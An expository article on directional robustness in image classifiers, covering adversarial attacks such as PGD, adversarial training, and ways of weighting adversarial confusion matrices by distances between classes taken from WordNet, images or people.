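# Directional robustness in image classifiers: are errors between dissimilar classes worse, and how can they be measured?

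## Image classifiers, attacks and the idea of directional robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Someone who knows the weights can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that such alterations do not change its labels.

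Directional robustness is a narrower idea that concerns which wrong label an attacked classifier gives, as well as whether the label is wrong. The usual measure of robustness counts a cat labelled "dog" and a cat labelled "truck" as one error each. Directional robustness distinguishes between them, on the view that the second is worse. The term comes from *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (2019), by Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari.

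### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and each value runs from 0 to 255. The network turns this list into one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

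Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the scores 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and truck. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the classifier returns the most probable label, "cat".

Training also requires a measure of how wrong an output is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Here it is −ln 0.705, or about 0.35. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.1, the loss would rise to about 2.3, whether the other 0.9 went to "dog" or to "truck". The standard loss therefore doesn't measure how dissimilar the confused classes are, which is the concern of directional robustness.

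### Bounded perturbations and PGD

An attacker's change to a picture is called a perturbation. Ideally, perturbations would be limited to changes people cannot see, but Zhang and Evans (2018) acknowledge in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* that this limit is hard to define rigorously. Like most researchers, they cap the perturbation's size instead. The usual cap, an infinity-norm bound written ε (epsilon), limits how much any single colour value can change. With ε = 8, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may change at once. Papers that rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1 write the same cap as 8/255, or about 0.03. Some experiments cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead. As Zhang and Evans say, neither cap is a good measure of what looks similar to people. Researchers still use them because they are easy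 to state and to compute with.

The standard attack within such a cap is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method. It runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture, staying within the cap.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each colour value, this tells whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
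3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone beyond the cap back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, y for the true label and Π for the projection:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 when training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. If the random start moves the earlier colour value of 120 to 117 and the gradient stays positive, the first five steps raise the value to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128, and it is still 128 after the seventh.

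### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attack above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label, say "truck", and then changes the image to lower the loss computed for that label. The update is the same except that "truck" replaces the true label and the plus sign becomes a minus.

The two behave differently in a way that matters for everything that follows. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient that an untargeted attack climbs works out as

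∇ₓL = Σ p(k) · (∇ₓz(k) − ∇ₓz(y)), summed over the wrong classes k.

Each wrong class contributes in proportion to the probability it already has. In the example, "dog" starts at 0.259 and "truck" at 0.035, so the first step gives about seven times as much weight to raising "dog" over "cat" as to raising "truck" over "cat". As the probability of "dog" grows, so does its weight. The attack therefore tends to favour classes that are already probable, though not always, because the scores of some classes respond more strongly to pixel changes than others. Consistent with this, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that most errors under untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10 confused one animal with another or one vehicle with another. A classifier that seldom mistakes cats for trucks under an untargeted attack may therefore do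 so readily under an attack that targets "truck".

Results for targeted attacks depend on how the experimenter chose the targets. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish between a random target, the easiest target to reach and the hardest. They call the hardest target the "worst case", meaning the worst for the attacker. Ma and colleagues use the same phrase for an attack that tries every eligible target until one works, which is the worst case for the defender.

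### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss on a training picture as large as possible. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss on average. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch of pictures before the training algorithm updates the weights on it. Since the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the procedure does not inherently penalize mistaking a cat for a truck more than mistaking it for a dog.

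Researchers measure a classifier's robustness by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under a given attack. Robust accuracy varies with the attack, so researchers need to state which one they used. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on untouched pictures, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The same architecture scored 95.2% on untouched pictures with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

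Newer models far exceed those 2017 figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The most robust of 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 93.6% accuracy on untouched pictures and 75.28% under attack. The average robust accuracy was 53.44%, and the best model without adversarial training reached 99.5% on untouched pictures. Bunzel lists the leaderboard's records for each model as the two accuracies, the architecture, the place and year of publication, and whether training used extra data. The list does not include the kind of error a model makes.

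### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table of a classifier's results, with one row for each true class and one column for each label the classifier can give. The entry in row i and column j counts the pictures of class i that the classifier labelled j, so the diagonal entries count correct answers and the rest count errors. When the test pictures have been attacked, the table is called an adversarial confusion matrix.

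Here are two invented classifiers, A and B, each tested on 100 attacked pictures per class.

| True class | A: "cat" | A: "dog" | A: "truck" | B: "cat" | B: "dog" | B: "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Dog | 44 | 50 | 6 | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| Truck | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Classifiers A and B each label 180 of the 300 pictures correctly, a robust accuracy of 60%, and their accuracies on each class are also equal. Any measure that uses only the diagonal of the confusion matrix therefore gives them the same score. But 89 of A's 120 errors swap cats and dogs, while 98 of B's 120 errors confuse an animal with a truck.

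Real matrices are also uneven along the diagonal. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) report an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats. They suggest that one cause is that cats have several neighbouring classes that a small perturbation can reach. In the internal representation of a second network, which they trained only on unperturbed images, cats lie near dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks.

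### Distance between classes

To treat "truck" as a worse answer than "dog", an experimenter needs a measure of how far each class is from "cat". Most work in this field takes this distance from a taxonomy, usually WordNet. WordNet is a machine-readable dictionary that groups synonyms into synsets (*Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata*, 2018). Its nouns form a hierarchy in which each synset falls under more general ones. For example, "bird" falls under "vertebrate", which falls under "organism".

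The standard distance between two classes on such a hierarchy is the height of their lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both. For example, a toy tree might have cat, dog and truck at height 0, "carnivore" and "motor vehicle" at height 1, "animal" and "vehicle" at height 2, and the root, "object", at height 3. The distance between cat and dog is then 1, because their lowest common ancestor is "carnivore", and the distance between cat and truck is 3, because only the root contains both. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, use this height as the severity of a mistake. For one of their training methods they divide it by the height of the tree, which would give 1/3 and 1 here. They say the scale is best thought of as logarithmic, because the number of classes under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height.

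A WordNet synset can have more than one parent, so the hierarchy is not strictly a tree, and Bertinetto and colleagues had to modify the part they used to make it one. A more basic concern is that WordNet records the meanings of words, while a network has only pixels to work from. Terzi and colleagues want a distance that reflects how different two classes look, but they use WordNet as a stand-in because this visual distance is hard to compute. They note that the stand-in fails for classes such as birds and airplanes, which look alike but have little in common in meaning. Still, the two kinds of distance overlap a good deal. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) sorted the classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in WordNet order and found the same groups they had seen in the confusion matrices of networks trained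 without the hierarchy.

### What "directional" means

Directional robustness is a classifier's resistance to attack, judged by which wrong class the attack produces as well as by whether the classifier errs. Robustness in the direction from cat to truck, for example, depends on the share of all attacked cat images that the classifier labels "truck", and a lower share means greater robustness. Classifier A above is far more robust than B in that direction (5% against 40%), but far less robust from cat to dog.

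In directional robustness, the direction runs from one class to another, such as from cat to truck. A perturbation also has a direction in the geometric sense, as a vector in a pixel space of 3,072 dimensions. Many different perturbations can turn the same cat into a "truck", and they all count the same in directional robustness. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) starts from the perturbation instead. It defines a "threat" for each change to an image and then weights it by the WordNet distance between class labels.

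Mistaking one class for another can also be more harmful than the reverse error. Zhang and Evans give the example of a malware detector, for which classifying a malicious program as benign is worse than the reverse. A distance cannot express this difference. The matrix of class distances that Terzi and colleagues use is symmetric by definition, so the value for mistaking a cat for a truck is the same as for mistaking a truck for a cat.

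Several other terms cover nearly the same ground:

- *Cost-sensitive robustness* is the term of Zhang and Evans. They put the harm of each change of class in a cost matrix, with a row for the true class and a column for the class an attacker might reach. The entries can be 0 or 1, for changes that do or do not matter, or any non-negative numbers.
- *Hierarchical adversarial robustness* comes from Ma and colleagues. They sort the classes into coarse groups and count an attack only if the wrong label falls in a different group from the true one. A cat labelled "dog" would not count at all, and "truck" and "airplane" would count equally.
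- *Adversarial severity* comes from Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*. They average the lowest-common-ancestor distance over the misclassified pictures and report it next to robust accuracy.
- *Targeted robustness*, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes it, is resistance to being pushed into one given label. It needs no distance between classes.

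The underlying measurement is older than these names. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) estimated how hard it is to alter a picture so that a classifier assigns it to a given class, and averaged the result for each pair of source and destination classes. Later researchers added a judgement about which pairs matter.

### The datasets

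Nearly all the evidence comes from five collections of labelled pictures.

| Dataset | Classes | Source of class distances or groups |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Animals and vehicles, or WordNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 coarse groups, or WordNet |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | WordNet |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | WordNet |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 1,010 | Biological taxonomy with 8 levels |

CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel pictures of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Its test set has exactly 1,000 pictures of each, according to Krizhevsky, one of its creators, so an entry of 25 in a confusion matrix for the full set means 2.5% of that class. Ten classes give only 90 directions to examine, so a reader can easily inspect the whole matrix. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000 directions. The version in common use has 1,281,167 training pictures and 50,000 validation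 pictures, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) reports, and each class corresponds to one WordNet synset. That makes 50 validation pictures per class on average, far too few to estimate most single entries, so researchers have to pool ImageNet errors by distance. Bertinetto and colleagues use a subset of 608 ImageNet classes, arranged in a tree of height 13. Their other dataset, iNaturalist, consists of photographs of living things, so its most distant errors are between branches of the tree of life.

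## Whether errors between dissimilar classes are worse

The main argument for directional robustness concerns harm. It runs as follows:

1. Some wrong labels do more harm than others.
2. Harm grows with the distance between the true class and the wrong one.
3. Class distance can therefore stand in for harm when researchers test or train a classifier.

Few people would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. If the second holds, researchers can use a hierarchy such as WordNet to determine how bad a mistake is, without asking anyone about its consequences. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, use distance for this reason. They write that people could assign the penalties by hand, but that this becomes unwieldy as the number of possible mistakes grows. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 already allow 9,900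 mistakes.

The second premise does not have to hold for every pair of classes. If distance tracked harm for most of the mistakes a classifier makes in practice, an average over those mistakes would still be informative. This argument is weaker for attacks, because an attacker can look for the exceptions.

### The examples behind the second premise

Abreu and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist or for a fallen branch. They consider the first mistake milder because a cyclist is closer in meaning to a pedestrian, which makes the car more likely to respond appropriately. This seems right for most cars, but the reason is that a car should slow down and leave room for pedestrians and cyclists alike, while it might reasonably drive over a small branch. If the car stopped for every obstacle in its lane, the two mistakes would be about equally harmful, although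 the distances between the classes would not have changed.

Abreu and colleagues' other example is a home-care robot that might mistake a phone for a plate and ruin it in the dishwasher, or serve a houseplant instead of a salad. They expect its owner to forgive it more readily for putting a place mat in the dishwasher. The harm in the phone example comes from the damage hot water does to a phone and from the phone's price. The opposite mistake, taking a plate for a phone, would only leave the owner with a dirty plate.

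Jeanneret and colleagues give an example from video surveillance. They say that changing the label "playing" to "running" is not severe, because the two are close in meaning, but that changing "robbing" to "running" may have severe consequences. They give no distances for these actions, and their experiments use photographs of living things. The second error is harmful because nobody responds to the robbery. The same would happen if the system labelled it "borrowing", which is arguably closer in meaning to "robbing" than "running" is.

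Terzi and colleagues write that a self-driving car that mistakes a cat for a dog should do no damage, while one that misclassifies a human could cause a disaster. They do not say what the car mistakes the human for, so their example compares two true classes and suggests that almost any wrong label for a human is dangerous. The same is true of an example in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020), which contrasts confusing dog breeds with failing to recognize a stop sign on a highway, again without saying what the sign is mistaken for.

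Directional robustness needs a comparison between two wrong labels for the same object. Of all these examples, only the pedestrian provides one.

In each example, the harm depends on what someone or something does in response to the label. Suppose a system responds to label j with action a(j), and let h(i, a) be the harm that results from taking action a towards an object of class i. The extra harm of labelling class i as j is then

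H(i, j) = h(i, a(j)) − h(i, a(i))

If two labels lead to the same action, giving either one to a particular object is equally harmful, however far apart the labels are. Distance therefore predicts H well only where similar classes require similar actions. This is plausible for many everyday objects, since people tend to treat things of one kind alike, but it can easily be false in a particular application.

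### Close classes with high stakes

The assumption that errors between dissimilar classes are worse might fail for skin cancer. A melanoma and a benign mole both grow from the skin's pigment cells and can look alike. Mistaking the melanoma for a mole may delay cancer treatment, while the reverse mistake may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A taxonomy that groups growths by cell type would put the two close together, while one that first separates benign from malignant growths would put them far apart. The second taxonomy's distances would match harm better, but only because its designers had already taken harm into account.

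In *H2EDL*, Liu and Zhuang (2026) train classifiers on aircraft and on skin lesions. The skin lesion taxonomy has four levels and 40 final classes. They report that when their method gets the final class wrong, it still gets the coarse category right 19% more often, with similar accuracy on the final classes. Whether this helps a patient depends on whether lesions in the same coarse category need the same treatment.

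Road signs are another such case. Two speed-limit signs are similar in meaning and appearance, but a car that confuses them may drive at twice the permitted speed. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a study of attacks that add misleading words to pictures, uses road signs to justify counting every wrong label as a successful attack, but its experiments use ImageNet classes, not road signs.

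Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as a road-sign error that leads to an accident. They leave the question open and say the answer may depend on the context, though they call errors between similar classes "plausible misclassifications". Their example contrasts two applications more than it contrasts similar and dissimilar classes, since mistaking one road sign for another is also an error between similar classes.

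Some mistakes are worse in one direction than in the other, like those of the malware detector described earlier. A distance between classes cannot express this because it is the same in both directions. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) includes a toy problem with coloured groups of points, where labelling a green point "blue" carries a penalty of 1 and every other mistake carries none. Mistakes between melanomas and moles are also worse in one direction, as are mistakes between phones and plates.

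### The security objection

Another objection is that class distance is irrelevant to security. Mopuri and colleagues, who favour measuring the severity of errors, grant that "from the robustness perspective, all label flippings should be treated equally". A change too small for people to notice should not affect the label. If it changes the label from one dog breed to another, the classifier is responding to details that people don't use, and an attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness to produce a more damaging label.

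Making a classifier more robust is usually said to lower its accuracy, so a defender has to choose which errors to guard against. Terzi and colleagues give some evidence about where accuracy falls most. They trained classifiers on two CIFAR-10 classes at a time, with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training had little effect on accuracy on unperturbed images for airplanes and horses, but lowered it sharply for cats and dogs. When they also made one class much rarer than the other, the adversarially trained cat-and-dog classifier did no better than guessing. They infer that defending every pair of classes against perturbations of the same size may be a mistake. It may be better to give up some robustness between cats and dogs, where it lowers accuracy most, and keep it between cats and trucks.

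This is a good reason for a defender to choose which mistakes to protect against, but a weaker reason to choose them by the distance between classes. A defender who knows which mistakes are most harmful can protect against those directly, as Zhang and Evans do with their cost matrix. Protection in proportion to distance would be weakest for the closest pairs, including some that are dangerous to confuse, such as melanomas and moles or two speed-limit signs. The case for using distance therefore seems strongest when there are too many classes for anyone to rate the harm of each mistake and no close pair is known to be dangerous to confuse.

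### Zhao, Dang and Larson's semantic mismatch

Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, go further and propose not counting some wrong labels as errors. Under the usual convention, an attack on a picture of a mug succeeds if the classifier labels it "cup". They would count the attack as a success only if the label had nothing to do with the picture, such as "turnip". Similarly, they would not call a picture of a basenji (a breed of dog) adversarial if the classifier labeled it "dog".

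They also had a practical reason. They wanted to attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, without knowing which labels it could return. If "basenji" was not among them, every answer would count as a mismatch, so counting mismatched labels would be meaningless.

Zhao and colleagues made three attacked versions of each of 400 ImageNet pictures, one with each of three loss functions. They used four public classifiers and a cap of ε = 16, and randomly assigned a wrong class as the target of each attack. They then gave all the pictures to two Google services, one that detects objects and one that labels the whole picture. A human judge compared the returned labels, at most ten per picture and service, with the true class, which took about 27 hours. An attack counted as successful if none of the labels fell within the true class's broader category.

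| Service | No related label, untouched pictures | No related label, strongest attack | Label related to the attacker's target, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 31.5% | 62.5% | 19.25% |
| Label detection | 9.75% | 35.0% | 6.25% |

Google's object detector returned nothing related to the true class for almost a third of the unmodified pictures. The strongest attack raised that rate by 31 percentage points, to 62.5%. For label detection, it raised the rate by about 25 points.

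The attacks also changed the kinds of things the judge detected. The object detector often found people in the untouched pictures and more often found animals in the attacked ones. In label detection, attacks led to more labels such as "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass", perhaps because the perturbations resemble brushwork or vegetation.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge how much the criterion depends on use. Someone who wants to hide from automated systems that their photographs show the inside of a home gains nothing if a classifier labels a bedroom "living room". The result also depends on what matters in the picture. For an attacked picture of an espresso, Google returned "tableware" and "dishware", which are unrelated to coffee but obviously related to the cup. A single judge made all these decisions, and Zhao and colleagues recommend that future work use several and measure how well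 they agree. The judge assessed whether labels were related, not harm, so the experiment shows that the criterion is workable but does not test the second premise.

### What people make of the errors

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) asked crowd workers whether they agreed with the labels a network gave to attacked pictures, with five workers judging each picture. When accepted labels were counted as correct, the network's error rate on these pictures fell from 92.04% to 76.78%. One picture showed a jeep that the network called an ambulance, apparently because of a red cross. The workers judged only whether a label was plausible, and a plausible label can still be harmful.

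*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) found that people can often work out which label a machine has given to an adversarial picture when they choose from a set of options. It mostly concerns pictures with visible patterns. It suggests that people probably could not do the same for the attacked photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon", in which the perturbation is too faint to see.

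*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) studies errors that are "perceptually and cognitively disturbing to humans". Kamberov considers the worst of these to be cases where a classifier gives different labels to two pictures that a person cannot tell apart, and calls such pictures adversarial Doppelgängers. The main example is a pair of cat pictures that look the same to most people, but which the network MobileNetV2 labels "Persian" and "tabby". Both labels are kinds of cat, so a taxonomy would rate this error among the mildest possible. If it still disturbs people, the reason is not class distance. Kamberov's definition requires only that the two labels differ, which makes it close to the security objection.

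Kamberov also argues that some classification tasks make these errors unavoidable. People may be unable to tell picture A from B, or B from C, and still see that A and C differ. If a long chain of such pictures leads from one class to another, the classifier has to change its label somewhere along the chain, and two neighboring pictures that look the same will get different labels. The argument is mathematical, and Kamberov does not report a study of how people react.

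None of these studies asked people how harmful an error would be, or whether they would still trust a classifier that made it. Abreu and colleagues write that "it can be assumed" that a robot that makes severe mistakes will lose its user's trust, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Researchers could test the second premise directly by showing people the same object under several wrong labels, some close to the correct one and some distant, and asking how harmful each mistake would be in a stated use. Without such a test, the premise is supported only by examples and intuition.

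### Distances from a taxonomy

Semantic distance, visual distance and harm are separate quantities, though researchers often use one as a proxy for another. Terzi and colleagues use WordNet distance as a proxy for visual distance, and Abreu and colleagues use it as a proxy for harm. It may be a better proxy for one than for the other.

There are several ways to turn a taxonomy into numbers. The simplest counts the steps on the shortest path between two classes. Abreu and colleagues use the inverse of this count, which they call path similarity. Jeanneret and colleagues use the height of the lowest common ancestor instead. Mopuri and colleagues use Wu-Palmer similarity, whose standard definition is

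Wup(x, y) = 2 · depth(c) / (depth(x) + depth(y))

where c is the lowest common ancestor and depth counts levels from the root, which has depth 1. Another measure takes all the categories that contain each class, including the class itself, and divides the number they share by the number in either set.

For the toy tree of cats, dogs and trucks described earlier, the four measures give:

| Measure | Cat and dog | Cat and truck |
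|---|---|---|
| Height of lowest common ancestor | 1 | 3 |
| Steps on the shortest path | 2 | 6 |
| Wu-Palmer similarity | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shared categories | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The Jiang-Conrath distance also takes account of how common each category is. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, compute it from the share p of all pictures that fall under each category:

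D(x, y) = 2 log p(c) − log p(x) − log p(y)

Suppose cats and dogs each make up 10% of a collection and carnivores 20%. With natural logarithms, the distance between cats and dogs is about 1.4. If more pictures of other carnivores raised the carnivore share to 40% while cats and dogs stayed at 10% each, the distance would double to about 2.8, although cats and dogs themselves would not have changed. In ImageNet, Deselaers and Ferrari obtain a distance of 3.87 between carnivores and primates and 9.04 between carnivores and fish.

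The choice among these measures seems to matter little. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) compared five of them on all pairs of CIFAR-100 classes. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.89, where 1 means that two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. As Brust and Denzler note, all five used the same WordNet hierarchy, so this agreement does not show that WordNet is right.

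### Distances from images and networks

There is no equivalent of WordNet for appearance. One option is to compare pictures directly, for example by averaging the squared differences between their colour values over many pairs. This is crude, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change the result considerably. Another option is to compare summaries of the pictures. GIST, which predates the current generation of neural networks, summarizes a scene by the strength and orientation of edges in its different regions.

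A trained network offers a further option. Its last layer has one list of weights for each class, and it multiplies these with the network's internal description of a picture to produce the class's score. The list works as a template for the class. Mopuri and colleagues measure the visual similarity of two classes by the cosine of the angle between their templates:

Vis(i, j) = (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖)

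The result is 1 if the templates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Mopuri and colleagues computed it for four ImageNet networks and found that the values agreed closely. The variance for a given pair of classes averaged 0.0006, a standard deviation of about 0.02.

Terzi and colleagues prefer the distance to a decision boundary, meaning how far a picture must change before the network switches from one class to the other. For a linear classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant b, the boundary between classes i and j is flat. The distance from a picture x to it is

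|(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + bᵢ − bⱼ| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The boundaries between classes could be calculated accurately for a linear classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For larger images and deep networks, the boundaries are curved surfaces in thousands of dimensions, so no simple formula gives them.

A network is likely to confuse classes that have similar templates or a boundary nearby. A score based on class distances taken from the network will therefore tend to rate its most common errors as mild, whatever they lead to in practice.

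Visual measures also agree with each other much less than semantic ones do. Brust and Denzler tested two direct comparisons of pixels, a measure of structural similarity, GIST, and a measure based on the confusions of five trained networks. The average rank correlation between these measures was 0.17, so a claim that errors are between "visually similar" classes means little unless the researcher states the measure. To make the confusion-based measure symmetric, Brust and Denzler averaged the confusion matrix with its transpose, which removed any difference between mistaking cats for dogs and mistaking dogs for cats.

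### Distances from text and from people

Text can also provide distances between classes. A language model, or an older method that learns from which words occur together, represents each class name as a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the names are. Abreu and colleagues mention earlier work that takes class embeddings from sources such as Wikipedia. *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval* (2018) instead computes embeddings from a hierarchy such as WordNet, so that the dot product of two embeddings corresponds to the semantic similarity of the classes.

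Text-based distances may measure something slightly different from taxonomic ones. Brust and Denzler distinguish semantic similarity, which depends only on the hierarchy of kinds, from semantic relatedness, which can include any link in meaning. Coffee and cups are related and often occur in the same sentence, but they are not similar kinds of thing. Labeling a picture of coffee as "cup" might therefore count as a milder error under a text embedding than under WordNet.

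Researchers can also ask people to rate how similar classes are, but this is slow because 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. Mopuri and colleagues give the number of classes as one reason for not doing it. It is also unclear whether the ratings would measure appearance alone. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), one group of participants arranged 100 photographs of scenes by similarity, and another group did the same with written descriptions of them. The two sets of judgements had a rank correlation of 0.781. The study used scenes rather than object classes, but the result suggests that people also consider meaning when they compare pictures. Brust and Denzler had left out visual measures designed to match human judgement because they could not guarantee that people keep appearance and meaning separate.

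### Where meaning and appearance disagree

Many pairs of classes, like birds and airplanes, are similar in appearance but not in meaning, or the reverse. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) compares each class's nearest neighbours in WordNet with its nearest neighbours in a network's outputs. The two lists were similar for "Egyptian cat" but very different for "mushroom" and "red wine".

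| Pair | Meaning | Appearance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and airplane | Distant | Close | Terzi and colleagues |
| Soccer ball and football helmet | Distant | Close | *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* |
| Brain coral and jackfruit | Wu-Palmer 0.46 | Template cosine 0.23 | Mopuri and colleagues |
| Orchid and sunflower | Close | Distant | Brust and Denzler |

The similarity scores for brain coral and jackfruit, 0.46 by Wu-Palmer and 0.23 by template cosine, can't be compared directly because the two measures are distributed differently. Half of all pairs of ImageNet classes have a Wu-Palmer score above 0.4, so 0.46 is ordinary. Template cosines are mostly close to zero, and 95% of pairs in GoogLeNet score below 0.1, so 0.23 puts brain coral and jackfruit among the most similar 5%. Both have a bumpy, repeating surface, and an attack that searches for the nearest decision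 boundary changed GoogLeNet's prediction from one to the other.

Some visual similarity has little to do with the objects themselves. Mopuri and colleagues found a template cosine of 0.25 between eggnog and mixing bowls, and pictures of eggnog nearly always include a bowl or similar container. They also found a cosine of 0.137 between yurts and mountains, which they attribute to similar outlines and to the sky and landscape behind both. Labeling a yurt "alp" is an easy error to understand from the photograph, but it isn't necessarily harmless.

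On average, however, classes that are closer in meaning also look more alike. Deselaers and Ferrari compared Jiang-Conrath distance in WordNet with visual distance for a version of ImageNet with more than 9 million pictures in 14,791 categories. Whether they described the pictures with GIST, colour histograms or counts of small visual patterns, categories further apart in WordNet looked more different. Brust and Denzler likewise found that WordNet similarity predicts visual similarity better than simply assuming that different classes look different. They also warn that wrong semantic information is much worse than none.

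Deselaers and Ferrari also repeated the GIST comparison on objects cropped from their backgrounds, using about 142,000 pictures. Among the closest categories, visual distance rose faster with semantic distance than it had for whole pictures, because related animals such as dogs and horses often share a background that makes whole pictures look alike. Among the most distant categories, it levelled off, whereas it had kept rising for whole pictures because animals and man-made objects appear in very different places. WordNet may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a wrong label is visually close to the true one, but a poor guide to which of two distant labels is visually further away.

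## Scores that weight a confusion matrix by class distance

Full confusion matrices are hard to compare across classifiers, so researchers usually want one or two numbers instead. If they have a distance for every pair of classes, they can multiply each entry by the distance between its two classes and add up the results.

Terzi and colleagues call this sum the weighted robustness score:

S = Σ c(i, j) · m(i, j), summed over all pairs of classes i and j

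Here m(i, j) is the entry of the adversarial confusion matrix for images of class i classified as j, and c(i, j) is the distance between the two classes. Correct answers add nothing to the score, because the distance from a class to itself is 0. A lower score is better, despite the word "robustness" in its name.

Terzi and colleagues fill the matrix with the classifier's predictions under an attack that uses the class distances to try to make distant wrong labels more probable. They report S as a difference from the score of a classifier with ordinary adversarial training, so most of their values are negative. The difference shows whether S rose or fell, but without the reference classifier's own S, a reader can't work out how far apart the confused classes were on average.

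### How S combines frequency and severity

Suppose the matrix contains counts for N attacked images, and the classifier gets E of them wrong. Then

S / N = (E / N) · (S / E)

The error rate is E/N, and the mistake severity is S/E, the total distance divided by the number of errors. Their product is S/N, the total distance per image. A classifier can lower S by making fewer errors or by confusing classes that are closer together, and S alone does not show which happened.

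Take three invented classifiers, each tested on 100 attacked images. Near errors have a distance of 0.2 and far errors a distance of 1.

| Model | Near errors | Far errors | S | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 1 = 14 | 14 / 30 = 0.47 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 12 / 60 = 0.20 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 | 6 / 30 = 0.20 |

Model B beats Model A on both scores while making twice as many errors. That ranking would be reasonable if the distances measured harm, because B's errors would then do slightly less harm in total than A's, and S would be the right number to compare. But a better S is weak evidence that a training method has moved errors to closer classes, because a method that turned A into B would also have added 30 errors. Only the comparison of A with C shows closer errors at equal accuracy, because both make 30 errors and the ten that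 were far in A are near in C.

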